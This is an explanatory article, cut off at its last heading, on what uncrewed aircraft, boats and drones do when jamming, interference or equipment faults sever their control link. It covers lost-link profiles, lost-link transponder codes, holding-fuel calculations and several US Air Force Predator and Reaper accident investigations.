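# What uncrewed vehicles do when jamming or a lost link cuts them off from their operators

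## What is lost when an uncrewed vehicle's link fails

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with nobody on board, controlled by a person elsewhere. Armed forces use them to watch an area, relay signals and attack. According to DARPA's *CODE*, a page on a finished programme of the US defence research agency, most military drones of the time needed a pilot and a sensor operator to control them continuously, and many analysts to read their data. The link is the radio or satellite connection between these people and the vehicle. When it fails, the vehicle keeps moving without them, and what it does next depends on what someone loaded into it beforehand.

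### Two directions and two routes

The FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, divides the link into an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which carries the aircraft's status back to the pilot. On a military drone, the uplink also controls the payload (cameras or weapons) and the downlink returns sensor data, as the textbook chapter *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency* explains. Drones flying together may exchange messages to keep clear of each other. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), a survey of civil uses, classifies these messages as a third flow of control information. They can continue when the link to the ground fails.

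Signals between an operator and an uncrewed vehicle travel by line-of-sight radio or satellite relay. Line-of-sight radio works only while the vehicle is in range of a ground antenna and nothing solid stands between them. Satellite relay also works beyond the horizon. Large military drones use both. *The Vulnerabilities of Unmanned Aircraft System Components* (Haider, 2021), written for the NATO-linked Joint Air Power Competence Centre, describes a launch crew near the runway who get the aircraft up by line-of-sight radio, then hand it over to a second crew, who control it by satellite and may be in their home country. Defense Daily reported that the US Air Force lost an MQ-1B Predator in September 2017 after its satellite link failed. The aircraft was flying in the US Central Command area, which includes the Middle East, under an Air Force wing in Nevada.

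According to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs's handbook chapter on human factors, a command takes around 100 milliseconds to travel from a nearby ground antenna to the aircraft, and most of that is signal processing. Over a satellite, the round trip from the pilot's command to the response on the pilot's display can take 1,000 milliseconds or more. Much shorter delays already make steering by hand harder, and an aircraft that needed constant correction to stay level could not survive an interruption in the link. Virtually every remotely piloted aircraft therefore has some automation on board, and its pilot supervises more than steers. Because of this automation, a large drone does not normally crash as soon as its link breaks, but continues on the last command it received.

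Continuing to follow that last command can be dangerous. Hobbs gives the example of a temporary turn towards rising ground. If the link drops before the pilot can send the follow-up command, the aircraft keeps following the first one. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022) includes a trial for the same problem in small drones that work indoors and underground. The operator sets the drone turning on the spot, then the testers switch on interference and note whether it keeps turning.

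The same handbook has testers grade control and video separately under interference, because one can fail without the other. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026), an experiment in detecting drones by their radio signals, used consumer drones that assign these links to different bands. The Hubsan H501S takes commands on one frequency band and sends video on another, the DJI Phantom 3 4K reverses the two bands, and the DJI Mavic Mini uses the same band for both. Interference on a single band could therefore block commands to one of the first two drones while its video continues, and block video from the other while its pilot can still steer it.

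If only the uplink fails, the operator cannot control the vehicle but can still see where it is heading and warn others. If only the downlink fails, the operator can order the vehicle home but cannot confirm that the order worked or approve anything that depends on seeing the scene. The vehicle can detect a failed uplink because its receiver stops picking up the operator's signal, but it cannot detect that its video has stopped arriving unless the ground station sends some acknowledgement. If both directions fail, the operator can neither see nor control the vehicle. A civil pilot usually loses contact with air traffic control too, since the pilot's voice normally travels up the same link and out through a radio on the aircraft. Hobbs quotes a crew who lost their link and then discovered that they did not have the controllers' phone number.

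### Four causes that look alike from on board

A control link can fail without enemy action, through equipment faults or human error. It may have many components, some in series and some in parallel, according to a document from the ITU, the UN agency for radio spectrum. A fault in any component in series cuts the pilot off, even if the operator doesn't own that component. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX*, an April 2026 Reuters report by Jeans, describes a US Navy test in August 2025 in which a global outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen uncrewed boats bobbing off the California coast and stopped work for almost an hour. The Navy had already had milder problems in tests in April 2025. According to TechRadar's *A Starlink outage left dozens of unmanned US Navy vessels stranded*, Starlink struggled to serve so many craft at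 once, and the radios and a Viasat network system also gave trouble. The human errors on Hobbs's list include disturbed plugs and cables, a wrongly selected frequency, and a screen lock that shuts the pilot out of the control station.

Terrain and the vehicle's own movement cause another group of link failures. Signal loss is measured in decibels, and each 10 dB of loss cuts the power to a tenth. According to *Requirements and Technologies Towards UAM* (2020), a paper on urban air transport, an obstacle in the path can weaken the signal by several tens of dB. A loss of 30 dB leaves a thousandth of the power. In *The Human Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs and Null collected 90 incidents of all kinds from 23 drone pilots. One pilot was flying about 90 kilometres from the antenna when a mountain peak blocked the signal for roughly one second, and the aircraft went into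 its emergency mode. The pilot had programmed the right mode, but attributed that to luck. An abrupt manoeuvre can also break the link, for instance by swinging an antenna away from the station.

Links can also fail because of accidental interference. *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (2026), a survey, describes battlefields where friendly radios, radars and data links interfere with each other by transmitting at once. Small drones commonly share frequencies with Wi-Fi and other household devices, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). In 2005 the GAO, the US congressional watchdog, found that most American military drones could not switch to another band when theirs became congested. The Pentagon responded by ordering the services to use common frequencies and a common data link.

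Jamming is the deliberate use of noise to drown out a signal so that the receiver cannot use it. How much harm it does depends on the phase of flight. Haider considers the satellite antenna on top of a large drone less vulnerable to interference from the ground, but says the aircraft may be lost if the line-of-sight radio link used for landing breaks.

All four causes produce much the same evidence on board, which is that usable commands have stopped arriving, but other information can sometimes help tell them apart. An outage that begins where the pilot's signal-coverage map shows a terrain shadow is probably caused by terrain. A strong noise reading can distinguish a swamped band from a dead transmitter, and the survey of traffic-management security reports promising research on software that recognises interference by its signature. Still, a friendly radio and a hostile one may leave similar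 traces, since the difference between them is intention. Even people with full records can have trouble working out afterwards how much each cause contributed. A US military report quoted in OODA Loop's *Drone flights over Iraq limited by electromagnetic interference* (2019) put the coalition's loss of surveillance coverage in one quarter at about 11 percent, a single figure that combined maintenance problems, disabled video equipment and interference.

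Knowing the cause would not be enough to predict how long the outage will last, either, because that depends on events elsewhere, such as how soon a technician finds the fault or whether the people running the jammer move. Hobbs gives a range from a few milliseconds to minutes or even hours. Designers therefore program the vehicle to wait for a preset interval. If the link is still down after that, the vehicle starts its lost-link profile, the route and actions that the crew loaded in advance.

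### Losing position as well as contact

Satellite navigation is separate from the link that carries the operator's commands. A receiver on the vehicle calculates its position using signals from GPS or a similar satellite system, so either the link or satellite navigation can fail while the other keeps working.

Near a front line, vehicles often lose the control link and satellite navigation together, partly because an enemy with reason to attack one has reason to attack the other. The navigation signal is very weak, and Haider compares its strength at the Earth's surface to a 25-watt light bulb seen from 10,000 miles. Not every failure is caused by an enemy. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from the association of air traffic control providers, lists solar effects and malfunctioning equipment among the causes.

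Besides jamming, navigation receivers face spoofing, in which somebody broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals that make the receiver compute a false position or time. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin that the EU's aviation safety agency issued in July, treats spoofing as the greater safety risk. Crews usually notice jamming at once because systems stop receiving, but they may take some time to notice spoofing. No cockpit alert distinguishes the two, and their side effects can look alike. A working group warned in material published by ICAO (2024), the UN's civil aviation body, that a receiver may appear normal after spoofing and still hold false data. The group put the number of spoofed flights at about 1,500 a day, up from 300 a day in the first half of 2024.

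An airliner that loses GPS still has two pilots in the cockpit and controllers on the radio. For a drone, losing both the link and its position is worse than losing either alone. An operator with a working link can steer the drone home without GPS by comparing the camera picture with a map, and a drone that still knows its position can follow a stored route home without the link. A drone that has lost both has no operator to correct it and no reliable position fix. If its GPS is being spoofed, it may fly its stored route in the wrong place.

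### What the missing person was doing

When the link fails, the operator can no longer do several jobs for the vehicle, and a machine can take over some of them far more easily than others. The decisions involved can be sorted into five kinds.

Automation already does most of the work of keeping the vehicle flying and safe, and the operator checks it. One of Hobbs's pilots put an aircraft into a holding pattern, saw it turn the wrong way, overrode it, and had to do so again. But remote pilots have poor information for these checks, since they cannot hear the engine or feel a climb. Another pilot did not learn that an aircraft had failed to level off until it was 300 feet past the altitude it should have held. Operators also watch for other traffic, which many drones have little means of detecting for themselves.

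To choose a route, the pilot works out before the flight where terrain will block the signal and how high the aircraft must fly to keep it. During the flight, the pilot agrees route changes with air traffic control. An operator also knows things that are not on any onboard map, for example that another unit has just moved into the valley ahead.

Continuing to observe after the link fails is also a choice. A drone's main camera sees a narrow patch of ground in detail and nothing around it, so a sensor operator has to pick where to look, and analysts, often in another country, interpret the pictures. Without the link, the vehicle may still be able to record, but nobody will see the recording until contact returns or the vehicle lands. By then it may be much less useful, and staying to make it uses fuel and risks the aircraft.

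Tasks have to be shared out only when several vehicles work together. Normally each vehicle has its own crew, and the crews settle among themselves who does what. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)*, a notice of early 2015, described what a team might do instead. One aircraft could locate a target with a long-range sensor and guide a less capable one to it, or help a neighbour that cannot navigate alone. Under CODE's design, the vehicles recommend such joint actions and one person, the mission commander, approves or disapproves them. Someone or something also has to reassign the work when the team loses an aircraft.

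The operator contributes most when the vehicle uses force. A person identifies the target, checks it against the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when, where and against whom it may use weapons), approves the attack, and can still call it off if the scene changes. Some drones now have target lock, software that follows a target the operator has already marked, so an attack may finish after the link drops. Whether a weapon may select the target itself is a question of law and policy, and the US rules depend on whether a person or the weapon makes the selection.

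### Authority given in advance

Delegated authority is the set of decisions that a vehicle may take without asking, fixed before contact is lost. It may cover less than the vehicle is able to do. A drone's software may be able to find a way round a storm or recognise a tank, but its commander may allow the first and forbid the second. The authority can vary by type of decision and be limited by place and time, as in an order to film a particular road for twenty minutes and then leave. Once the link is lost, nobody can change the authority, even if it doesn't suit the situation the vehicle meets.

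A lost link causes the most difficulty when the vehicle normally needs a supervisor's approval to act, because someone must decide in advance whether silence counts as refusal or consent. If it counts as refusal, anyone with a jammer can stop the mission, but if it counts as consent, the vehicle gains more freedom to act whenever it is jammed, a cable comes loose, or a mountain blocks the signal for a second. The vehicle usually cannot tell these causes apart, so its commander has to choose a rule that is acceptable for all of them. That leaves the question of which of the five kinds of decision a vehicle should take alone, on what terms, and which should wait until the operator is back.

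## Programming what one aircraft does when its link drops

A lost-link profile normally contains a route, the altitudes to fly, a place to wait and a place to end the flight. *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* describes one for the Shadow, a small US military reconnaissance drone, on flights in American airspace under an FAA waiver. US Air Force accident reports describe the equivalent for two larger armed aircraft, the MQ-1 Predator and the MQ-9 Reaper. Their crews call the profile the emergency mission.

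### Loading the profile and keeping it current

Shadow crews enter the lost-link profile in their mission-planning software before launch. The profile depends on a single map point, the "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point", where the aircraft waits and then, if necessary, comes down.

A Reaper's profile is a list of waypoints, each with a position, a height and other settings. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a Reaper that crashed in May 2017 describes how one pilot carried out the procedure. Before taking control, the pilot checked and saved a ready-made profile in the ground control station. The pilot also has to send the profile to the aircraft while the uplink still works, because the aircraft can't get the saved copy after the link fails. If the aircraft later loses its uplink, it flies the last version it received.

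Profiles go out of date as the aircraft moves, so Reaper crews change the entry waypoint, the point at which the aircraft would join the stored route. A crew bringing the aircraft home by satellite periodically moves this point forward to keep it ahead of the aircraft. When the launch crew near the runway take over, their checklist includes setting a new entry point and sending their own profile. The descent checklist includes doing both again if needed. Any change, even a new height for one waypoint, stays in the ground station until the pilot sends the profile again.

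When a pilot sends a new lost-link profile, the only evidence of sending it is a message that appears briefly on one screen, and the checklist did not require anyone to look for it. The message shows only that the ground station was transmitting. On the 2017 flight, the message appeared but the aircraft kept the old profile.

Other operators can change the lost-link route during a flight. *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2023), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes how the operator of a 180 kg surveillance drone agrees the route with air traffic control before take-off and can change it if the weather or traffic changes.

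### From the last command to the holding point

The Shadow waits a preset 15 seconds before starting its lost-link profile. An aircraft flying at 130 km/h covers about 540 metres in that time. A later section discusses the drawbacks of waiting and how long the delay should be.

Under the FAA's 2016 notice to controllers, *N JO 7110.724 5-2-9 UAS Lost Link*, the failure of either the uplink or the downlink counts as a lost link. A Reaper starts its emergency mission when it loses the uplink, but it has no automatic response to a failed downlink. If the downlink fails, the crew's emergency procedure is to switch off the uplink, which starts the emergency mission. They give up their remaining control because they cannot safely steer an aircraft when they cannot see what it is doing, and on the emergency mission they at least know where it should be going.

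The aircraft then changes or holds its height. The Reaper in the 2017 accident had been descending to land, but climbed past 12,500 feet after its crew cut the uplink. A higher aircraft clears terrain and has a longer line-of-sight radio range. Over flat ground, the distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres, which is about 160 km at 5,000 feet and 250 km at 12,500 feet.

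When its link drops, the Shadow flies to its holding point without climbing. It flies at 2,000 feet above the ground, or at its mission height if that is lower, and always stays above 500 feet. Its recovery parachute works only between 500 and 2,000 feet, so the Shadow reaches the place where it may have to come down at a height from which the parachute can open.

The order of the next steps differs between aircraft:

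- The Shadow goes straight to its point, circles for up to an hour, and comes down there.
- The British AR5 can circle first, and after a set period flies a "rally route" to a safe place closer to its operators.
- The Reaper follows its waypoints from the mission area back towards the airfield. 
- The Predator's profile, according to a U.S. Air Force report of the same title on an aircraft lost in Afghanistan in July 2011, would have sent it to a designated location to await its link.

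### What the crew do while the aircraft flies itself

According to the Predator report, the crew's displays froze at 19:53 and warned of lost data. The crew ran the lost-link checklist, which told them to disable the satellite command link and mute its signal, presumably so that the aircraft would start its lost-link profile. At 19:56 they asked air traffic control to look for the aircraft on radar. At 20:05 they asked the launch crew, about 20 nautical miles from its last position, to try to pick it up by line-of-sight radio. Nobody found it, and at 23:04 the operations centre reported that it had crashed, based on when its fuel should have run out.

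Reaper crews have more options, and the 2017 crew seem to have tried them all. They turned the ground antenna by hand and changed its beam from narrow to wide. A second crew switched on another ground station. On a contractor's advice, they also transmitted commands blind on the aircraft's known frequencies, with the antenna pointed roughly towards it. Finally, they asked the satellite crew to take the aircraft back, but the launch crew had already switched off its satellite modem, and only a command over the uplink could turn it on again.

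Some of these attempts work only if the aircraft is transmitting. In the 2017 profile, the first several waypoints turned off the transmitters that send the downlink to the launch crew's antenna, and the last ones turned them back on near the airfield. This was standard practice among satellite crews. The investigators give no reason for it, though turning off transmitters makes an aircraft harder to locate by its radio signals. Near the start of such a route, a launch crew will receive no downlink even if its equipment is working perfectly.

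A second link makes this much easier. An antenna fault cut the AR5's main satellite link over the English Channel in January 2023. The aircraft began its lost-link flight inside the airspace set aside for it, and about two minutes later a backup satellite channel from a different provider came online. The pilot flew the aircraft closer to base, where it could also use direct radio and the mobile phone network, and it landed normally. The manufacturer planned for later versions to connect the backup automatically whenever fewer than two links were available. In February 2025 another AR5 lost contact when its ground station lost power, which AAIB (2025) traced partly to poor cable labelling. The aircraft flew a holding pattern until the crew had set up an emergency connection and could fly it home.

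If the link cannot be restored, the profile ends the flight. After an hour without a link, the Shadow's termination system stops the engine so that the propeller cannot damage the parachute, then opens the parachute. The AR5 can land automatically. The Reaper is best recovered by a launch crew taking control of it near the airfield, so its transmitters turn back on at the last waypoints.

If the aircraft stops following the profile, which pilots call a fly-away, Shadow crews must give controllers its last known position and height, its direction of flight and how much flying time its remaining fuel allows. Controllers can use this to work out how far the aircraft could get and which other aircraft to move.

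### Return-to-home on small drones

Most small camera drones have a simpler version called return-to-home. At take-off the drone records its position from satellite navigation. If the controller's signal stops for a few seconds, the drone climbs to a height the pilot chose beforehand, flies in a straight line to the recorded position and lands. On many models the pilot can instead set it to hover or descend where it is.

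Nobody plans a route around towns or other aircraft, so the drone relies mainly on its height setting to avoid hazards that a Reaper avoids by following waypoints. The drone may hit a building or tree if the height is set lower than the tallest one on the line home. The recorded position can also become a bad place to land, for example when the pilot took off from a boat that has since moved. The return function can fail if the drone loses satellite navigation along with its link.

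Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, advises setting the home position deliberately and choosing several landing places. If the link drops, it advises restarting the controller, trying to fly home by hand, and noting the drone's last location, height and heading. CAP Drone Wiki's *Lost Link*, a reference page for small-drone crews, begins with checking the signal indicator and calling out "Lost Link" to alert everybody nearby. Without a working fallback, a small aircraft may keep flying. A 4 kg model aircraft lost its radio link at a flying club in Derbyshire in May 2026 and flew away, and nobody had found it when the Air Accidents Investigation Branch listed the case in AAIB (2026).

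### How air traffic controllers find out

Larger drones in controlled airspace carry a transponder, a radio that answers radar with a four-digit code. Some codes have fixed meanings, such as 7700 for a general emergency, 7600 for a radio failure and 7500 for a hijack. In the United States, 7400 means that a drone has lost its control link. The aircraft has to switch to this code itself because its pilot no longer can.

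The FAA introduced 7400 in October 2016. Its current instructions to controllers, in FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, tell a controller who sees the code to:

1. find out the drone's lost-link procedure, which is in its airworthiness certificate or its waiver;
2. coordinate as necessary so that the drone can carry out that procedure;
3. inform the supervisor, when feasible, so that someone can record the event;
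4. handle the drone under the emergency rules if it departs from the procedure or something else goes wrong.

In the second step, the controller moves the other aircraft, because neither the controller nor the pilot can direct the drone while the link is down. The controller has to rely on the prediction of what the drone will do, so agreements made before the flight matter a great deal. FAA's *Section 5. 14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations* calls for local agreements between drone operators and control centres to cover fly-aways and lost links, including the places where a flight may end, unless the waiver already covers them.

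A drone that loses its link may not transmit 7400. The FAA says drones "may" transmit it, and the agency's pilot manual, *AIM* (2023), tells controllers and pilots to expect 7600 from a drone that is not programmed for the newer code. A controller could then mistake the drone for an airliner with a broken radio, whose pilots can still see and avoid other traffic. *Squawk 7400*, an article on the flight-tracking site Flightradar24, gives this as the argument for a separate code. On American screens, the drone's label shows "LLNK" or "LL" instead of 7400, according to *5-2-6. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, an annotated copy of the FAA paragraph.

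Even with the right label, the controller needs time to respond. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, had controllers manage simulated traffic in which a drone lost its link. They varied how long the controller waited for the drone's route after the code appeared (one or four minutes) and how long the drone then flew before its first turn (two or four minutes). The controllers could cope with waiting four minutes for the route but preferred one. When the drone turned after only two minutes, they often had not finished entering its new route. They strongly preferred an automatic update on their screens to a paper copy from a manager or a call from the pilot.

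The researchers recommended giving controllers the route within two minutes and having the drone wait at least four more minutes before turning. A drone could therefore fly straight for six minutes, or 30 km at 300 km/h. The Shadow turns toward its holding point after 15 seconds, which is reasonable only because it stays in airspace assigned to it under its waiver, where controllers have less traffic to move out of its way. An aircraft crossing ordinary airways would need to wait much longer before turning.

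The UK adopted 7400 as an emergency transponder code for lost links on 7 May 2026. Under the UK CAA's *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026), the drone's operator briefs controllers on the lost-link route before the flight, and the pilot contacts them during the outage. If the drone transmits 7400 but flies a different route, controllers treat it as an unknown aircraft. A companion CAA amendment requires the drone's label to flash "LST LNK".

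There is no worldwide equivalent yet. According to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*, the American standards body RTCA has published a common lost-link procedure, DO-400, meant to replace waivers written for individual aircraft, but the FAA would have to adopt it formally. ICAO is also working on a common procedure. Its technical commission has recommended postponing the first international operating rules for remotely piloted aircraft to November 2030, according to *B.3.1.8 RPASP*, a paper from the controllers' federation IFATCA.

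### Return, hold, come down or continue

Most profiles combine two or more of four basic actions. The best choice depends heavily on whether anyone is trying to shoot the aircraft down.

Returning home requires the largest fuel reserve, because the crew must always keep enough for the whole trip back, which shortens the time they can spend on the task. It is easy to justify in peacetime because the operator gets the aircraft back, controllers can learn the route beforehand, and planners can keep the route away from towns. Near an enemy, it keeps the aircraft from being captured, but anyone who can track the aircraft learns the direction of its base. If a small drone flies straight back to its pilot, its track may reveal the pilot's location.

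Holding suits short outages best. If the AR5 had gone straight to an automatic landing in January 2023, an interruption of about two minutes would have ended its flight. A circling aircraft occupies a small block of airspace that controllers can keep clear, and a planner can put that block over the sea or empty land. But circling burns fuel without bringing the aircraft closer to home. In war, an aircraft that stays in one place and repeats its path is also an easy target, and if the holding point is within the jammer's range, the link may never return.

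Coming down early saves fuel and quickly clears the airspace for other aircraft. It also endangers people below, and without a link no operator can check the ground. According to AAIB investigators, when a drone left its permitted area during a December 2025 test flight over Salisbury Plain, its operator ended the flight only after confirming that it was over a safe area. A lost-link profile has to name in advance a place that will still be empty hours later. British regulators nonetheless require the AR5 to have a mechanism that will land it if its control systems fail, presumably because it would otherwise fly on until it ran out of fuel. Near a front line, coming down is the worst choice for secrecy. The Shadow's parachute is meant to minimize damage to the aircraft, which would also help anyone who captured it.

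An aircraft that continues its mission after losing its link uses only the fuel already set aside for it. For a while this also suits air traffic controllers, because the aircraft stays on the route they already have. It remains where the crew wanted it and may record pictures for later. But it spends longer near whatever cut the link, with nobody to notice a new threat or another aircraft in its way. An enemy who sees it fly on also learns that jamming alone does not stop it.

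Transponder codes are not secret. If an aircraft switches to 7400, the lost-link code, over a battlefield, anyone with a suitable receiver can learn that the jamming has worked. The code helps controllers keep aircraft apart, but programming an aircraft to send it within range of an enemy makes little sense.

For peacetime flights, the best default seems to be for the aircraft to hold briefly and then return, with an empty site as a backup. Near enemy forces, the hold is the weak part of that plan, so a planner would want to keep it short or move it farther from them.

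Public documents give little detail on what a lost-link profile does with weapons on board. The Predator lost in 2011 carried a Hellfire missile, but the account of its emergency mission covers only the flight to a designated location to wait for the link. If the profile does nothing with the missile, a returning aircraft carries it over whatever lies on the route, and one that crashes leaves it in the wreckage. An armed aircraft therefore needs a more remote route and ditching site than an unarmed one.

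### Working out when to leave the hold

The time an aircraft can spend circling depends on the fuel it needs afterwards. The rule is:

holding time = (fuel when the link fails − fuel to reach the holding point − fuel from there to the recovery site − reserve) ÷ fuel burned per hour while holding

The numbers in this example are invented. A drone loses its link at 14:00 with 60 litres of fuel. It cruises at 120 km/h and burns 10 litres an hour, or 8 litres an hour while circling. The holding point is 60 km away, so it arrives at 14:30 with 55 litres left. Site A, the drone's home airfield, is 240 km from the holding point. Site B, a smaller strip, is 120 km from the holding point and 144 km from site A. The crew want 7 litres in the tanks at landing.

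In still air, the flight to A takes two hours and 20 litres. With the reserve, that is 27 litres the aircraft must not touch, which leaves 28 for circling. At 8 litres an hour they last three and a half hours, so it must leave by 18:00. The same sum gives the other departure times:

| Plan | Fuel kept back (litres) | Fuel for holding (litres) | Latest departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to B | 17 | 38 | 19:15 |
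| Fly to A | 27 | 28 | 18:00 |
| Fly to A against a 30 km/h headwind | 33.7 | 21.3 | 17:10 |
| Fly to A, with enough left to go on to B | 39 | 16 | 16:30 |

The headwind cuts holding time by 50 minutes, because the drone then covers only 90 km per hour of cruising. Nobody can send a new forecast to an aircraft without a link, so a careful planner uses the worst wind expected. The last row covers the case in which the drone reaches A and finds it unusable. Allowing for this cuts holding time by an hour and a half, which is worthwhile only if the drone could find out that A is unusable, for instance from a crew at A who regain contact by line-of-sight radio.

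These times apply only if the link fails with 60 litres on board. A fixed one-hour hold followed by a flight to A, in still air and from the same distance, would require 40 litres: 5 to reach the holding point, 8 to circle for an hour, 20 to reach A and 7 in reserve. If the link failed with less than that, the drone would use some of its reserve. Below 32 litres, it could not reach A by way of the holding point with its reserve intact, even without circling. For B, the limit is 22 litres. The crew therefore have to change the profile as the tanks empty, first by shortening the hold, then by switching to B, and finally by naming a ditching site closer than either.

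## How programmed lost-link responses have failed

Several published US Air Force accident reports concern a Predator or Reaper whose lost-link profile did not bring it home. For each accident, an officer interviewed witnesses, studied the ground station's recordings and the manufacturer's analysis of them, and gave an opinion on the cause. Where they found a cause, it was a fault, a mistake or interference from friendly equipment, not enemy action.

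### A crew who believed the aircraft was flying home

The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) on a Predator lost on 8 March 2016 describes a lost-link profile that worked until somebody interrupted it. A crew in Nevada were flying the aircraft in the Central Command area, climbing north-west towards their working area. The pilot had 74 hours on the type. An instructor had joined them unannounced, and during a discussion of the correct climbing speed, the pilot and sensor operator forgot to move the profile's entry point and flew past it. At about 14:54 UTC, as the pilot tried to correct this, the pilot's console froze and the link failed in both directions.

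The crew had a checklist for a frozen console and another for a lost link, but none for both at once. On the instructor's advice, they started with the lost-link checklist. Its first step was to disable the uplink, which they could not do because the console was frozen, so they turned to the other checklist. By 15:06 they had moved control to the sensor operator's console. The lever that had been zooming the camera now worked as the throttle, and it was at idle. The checklist did not tell them to match the lever's position to that of the pilot's throttle before switching.

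For five to seven seconds the link worked in both directions, and the display showed the aircraft heading south on its lost-link profile, as it should have been. Then the picture disappeared again. At about the same time, the wing's operations centre phoned to say that the satellite station had muted the uplink, which forces the aircraft into its profile. The instructor asked the centre to have it unmuted. The uplink came back but the downlink didn't, and the crew assumed that both were still down.

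The aircraft then left its profile and turned back to the north-west heading set earlier. It was also set to hold its airspeed, which it could do only by descending because the engine was idling. It dropped below radar coverage at 15:14 and probably hit the ground at about 15:21. The Air Force put the loss at $4,216,800, including munitions.

The board's president found that the crew had no reasonably discernible sign that the uplink was still working. He also blamed the two checklists and the confusion over who was in charge. The pilot thought the instructor had taken over the emergency, while the instructor thought he was there to observe. General Atomics, the manufacturer, suspected that wrong encryption keys on the second console had blocked the downlink. The president gave this little weight because downlinks often failed anyway.

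Without a downlink, a crew cannot tell whether an aircraft is flying its programmed lost-link profile or following their controls. Switching off the uplink ensures that it is not following their controls. More experienced Predator pilots already did this first when a console froze, contrary to the checklist. The board president thought their practice was clearly better and judged that muting the uplink would have improved the chances of recovering the aircraft.

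### A profile that led away from the airfield

The crew of the Reaper lost on 6 May 2017 switched off the uplink, but the aircraft started an old lost-link profile because it had never received the new one. An earlier section described how the new profile failed to reach the aircraft and why the crew could not reconnect. The U.S. Air Force investigation also explains how the link failed and why following the old profile led to the loss of the aircraft.

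The Reaper was approaching its airfield when static appeared on the crew's screens. On the ground, the crew of another Reaper had set its transmitters to high power for taxi checks. The two ground antennas pointed roughly towards each other's aircraft. Their frequencies were as far apart as the manual required, but interference was still common at that base. At 20:25:13 UTC the screens became unreadable. The sensor operator twice radioed all other crews to switch to low power, and the other Reaper's crew confirmed at 20:26:03 that they were in low power. By about then, the landing crew had followed their emergency procedure and cut the uplink. Nobody can know whether the picture would have returned if they had waited a few more seconds.

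The aircraft then flew away from the airfield. The satellite crew had updated the entry point on the way home, but had left the waypoints already passed in the list. Shortly before the link failed, the landing pilot set the entry point to waypoint one. This would have kept the aircraft near the airfield under the landing crew's profile, but the satellite crew's profile was still on board, and its waypoint one was far back in the mission area. The manufacturer's review of the recordings suggests that the aircraft received the new entry point without the new route.

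Radar and another Reaper's camera tracked the aircraft as it flew away with its landing gear down. It did not have enough fuel to complete the route and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed, still following its waypoints. The loss came to $10,310,434.

The board's president named two causes, the interference and the failure to send the landing crew's profile. He said two common practices also contributed. Launch crews switched off the satellite modem before landing, to get ahead on their checklists and free the satellite crew for other work, and satellite crews did not delete old waypoints before handing an aircraft over. Switching off the modem early broke no rule. The pilot missed two more chances to send the profile during the descent, probably because he believed it was already on board. He was new to the base, and an instructor had watched his first attempt to send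 it.

The aircraft did not malfunction and flew the stored route as programmed. If it had sent its stored profile back to the crew, they could have compared it with their own and seen the mismatch up to 20 minutes before it mattered.

### When the link fails on the runway

Climbing, holding and returning are responses for an aircraft that is already flying. If a Predator loses its uplink during take-off at more than 40 knots, it applies full power, keeps to the runway heading and takes off by itself.

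According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, a Predator's programmed lost-link response failed in an accident on 28 April 2015. Crews make first contact with every aircraft on a default frequency, then switch to an assigned one, but this pilot did not switch. Three of the base's six ground antennas were transmitting on the same or similar frequencies. The crew's transmitter was also producing only about 0.5 percent of its normal power, which had been enough for taxiing.

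The uplink dropped about 20 seconds into the take-off run, just after the aircraft passed 40 knots. The aircraft was drifting left, and the pilot kept adding right rudder, but the commands were no longer arriving. When the warnings appeared, the pilot told the sensor operator to switch off the transmitter to keep the pilot's commands from interfering with the automatic take-off. The pilot had to give the order three times, and it took about six seconds.

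During that gap the uplink returned for a moment, and the aircraft received the commands to apply right rudder and idle the engine. It swerved across the runway. The pilot countered with left rudder, but the link had failed again. The lost-link logic restored full power and straightened the nose wheel, but by then the aircraft was heading about 30 degrees away from the runway. It ran off the edge too slowly to fly, and the rough ground tore off its landing gear and tails. The damage was estimated at $4.66 million.

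The president listed the wrong frequency, the weak transmitter and the slow response as contributing factors. He said the stray command had greatly reduced the automatic take-off's chances of working, but did not claim that it would otherwise have worked.

The return of the uplink caused both this accident and the one in March 2016, because it gave the aircraft control settings that did not suit its situation. In one, the pilot had been steering without effect against a drift, and in the other, a zoom lever had become a throttle. Both accidents suggest that a crew should treat reconnecting as a hand-over and match their controls to what the aircraft is doing before they transmit again.

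An aircraft that loses its link while rolling out after landing has no useful route to follow. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021) describes a Reaper landing at Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait on 24 September 2020 when a crew from another unit tried to launch a second Reaper on the same line-of-sight frequency. The first aircraft lost its uplink, turned left out of control, left the runway and suffered catastrophic damage.

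A Reaper crew also cut the link deliberately during take-off, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. After a warning message, the sensor operator called for the crew to abandon the take-off, although the aircraft had already reached its lift-off speed of 78 knots. Once it was airborne, the pilot told the sensor operator to "Kill the GDT", the ground antenna's transmitter, presumably so that the aircraft would fly itself. It never rose above 18 feet, hit the runway again and veered off to the left, where all three landing gears collapsed.

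### Aircraft that never began their profile

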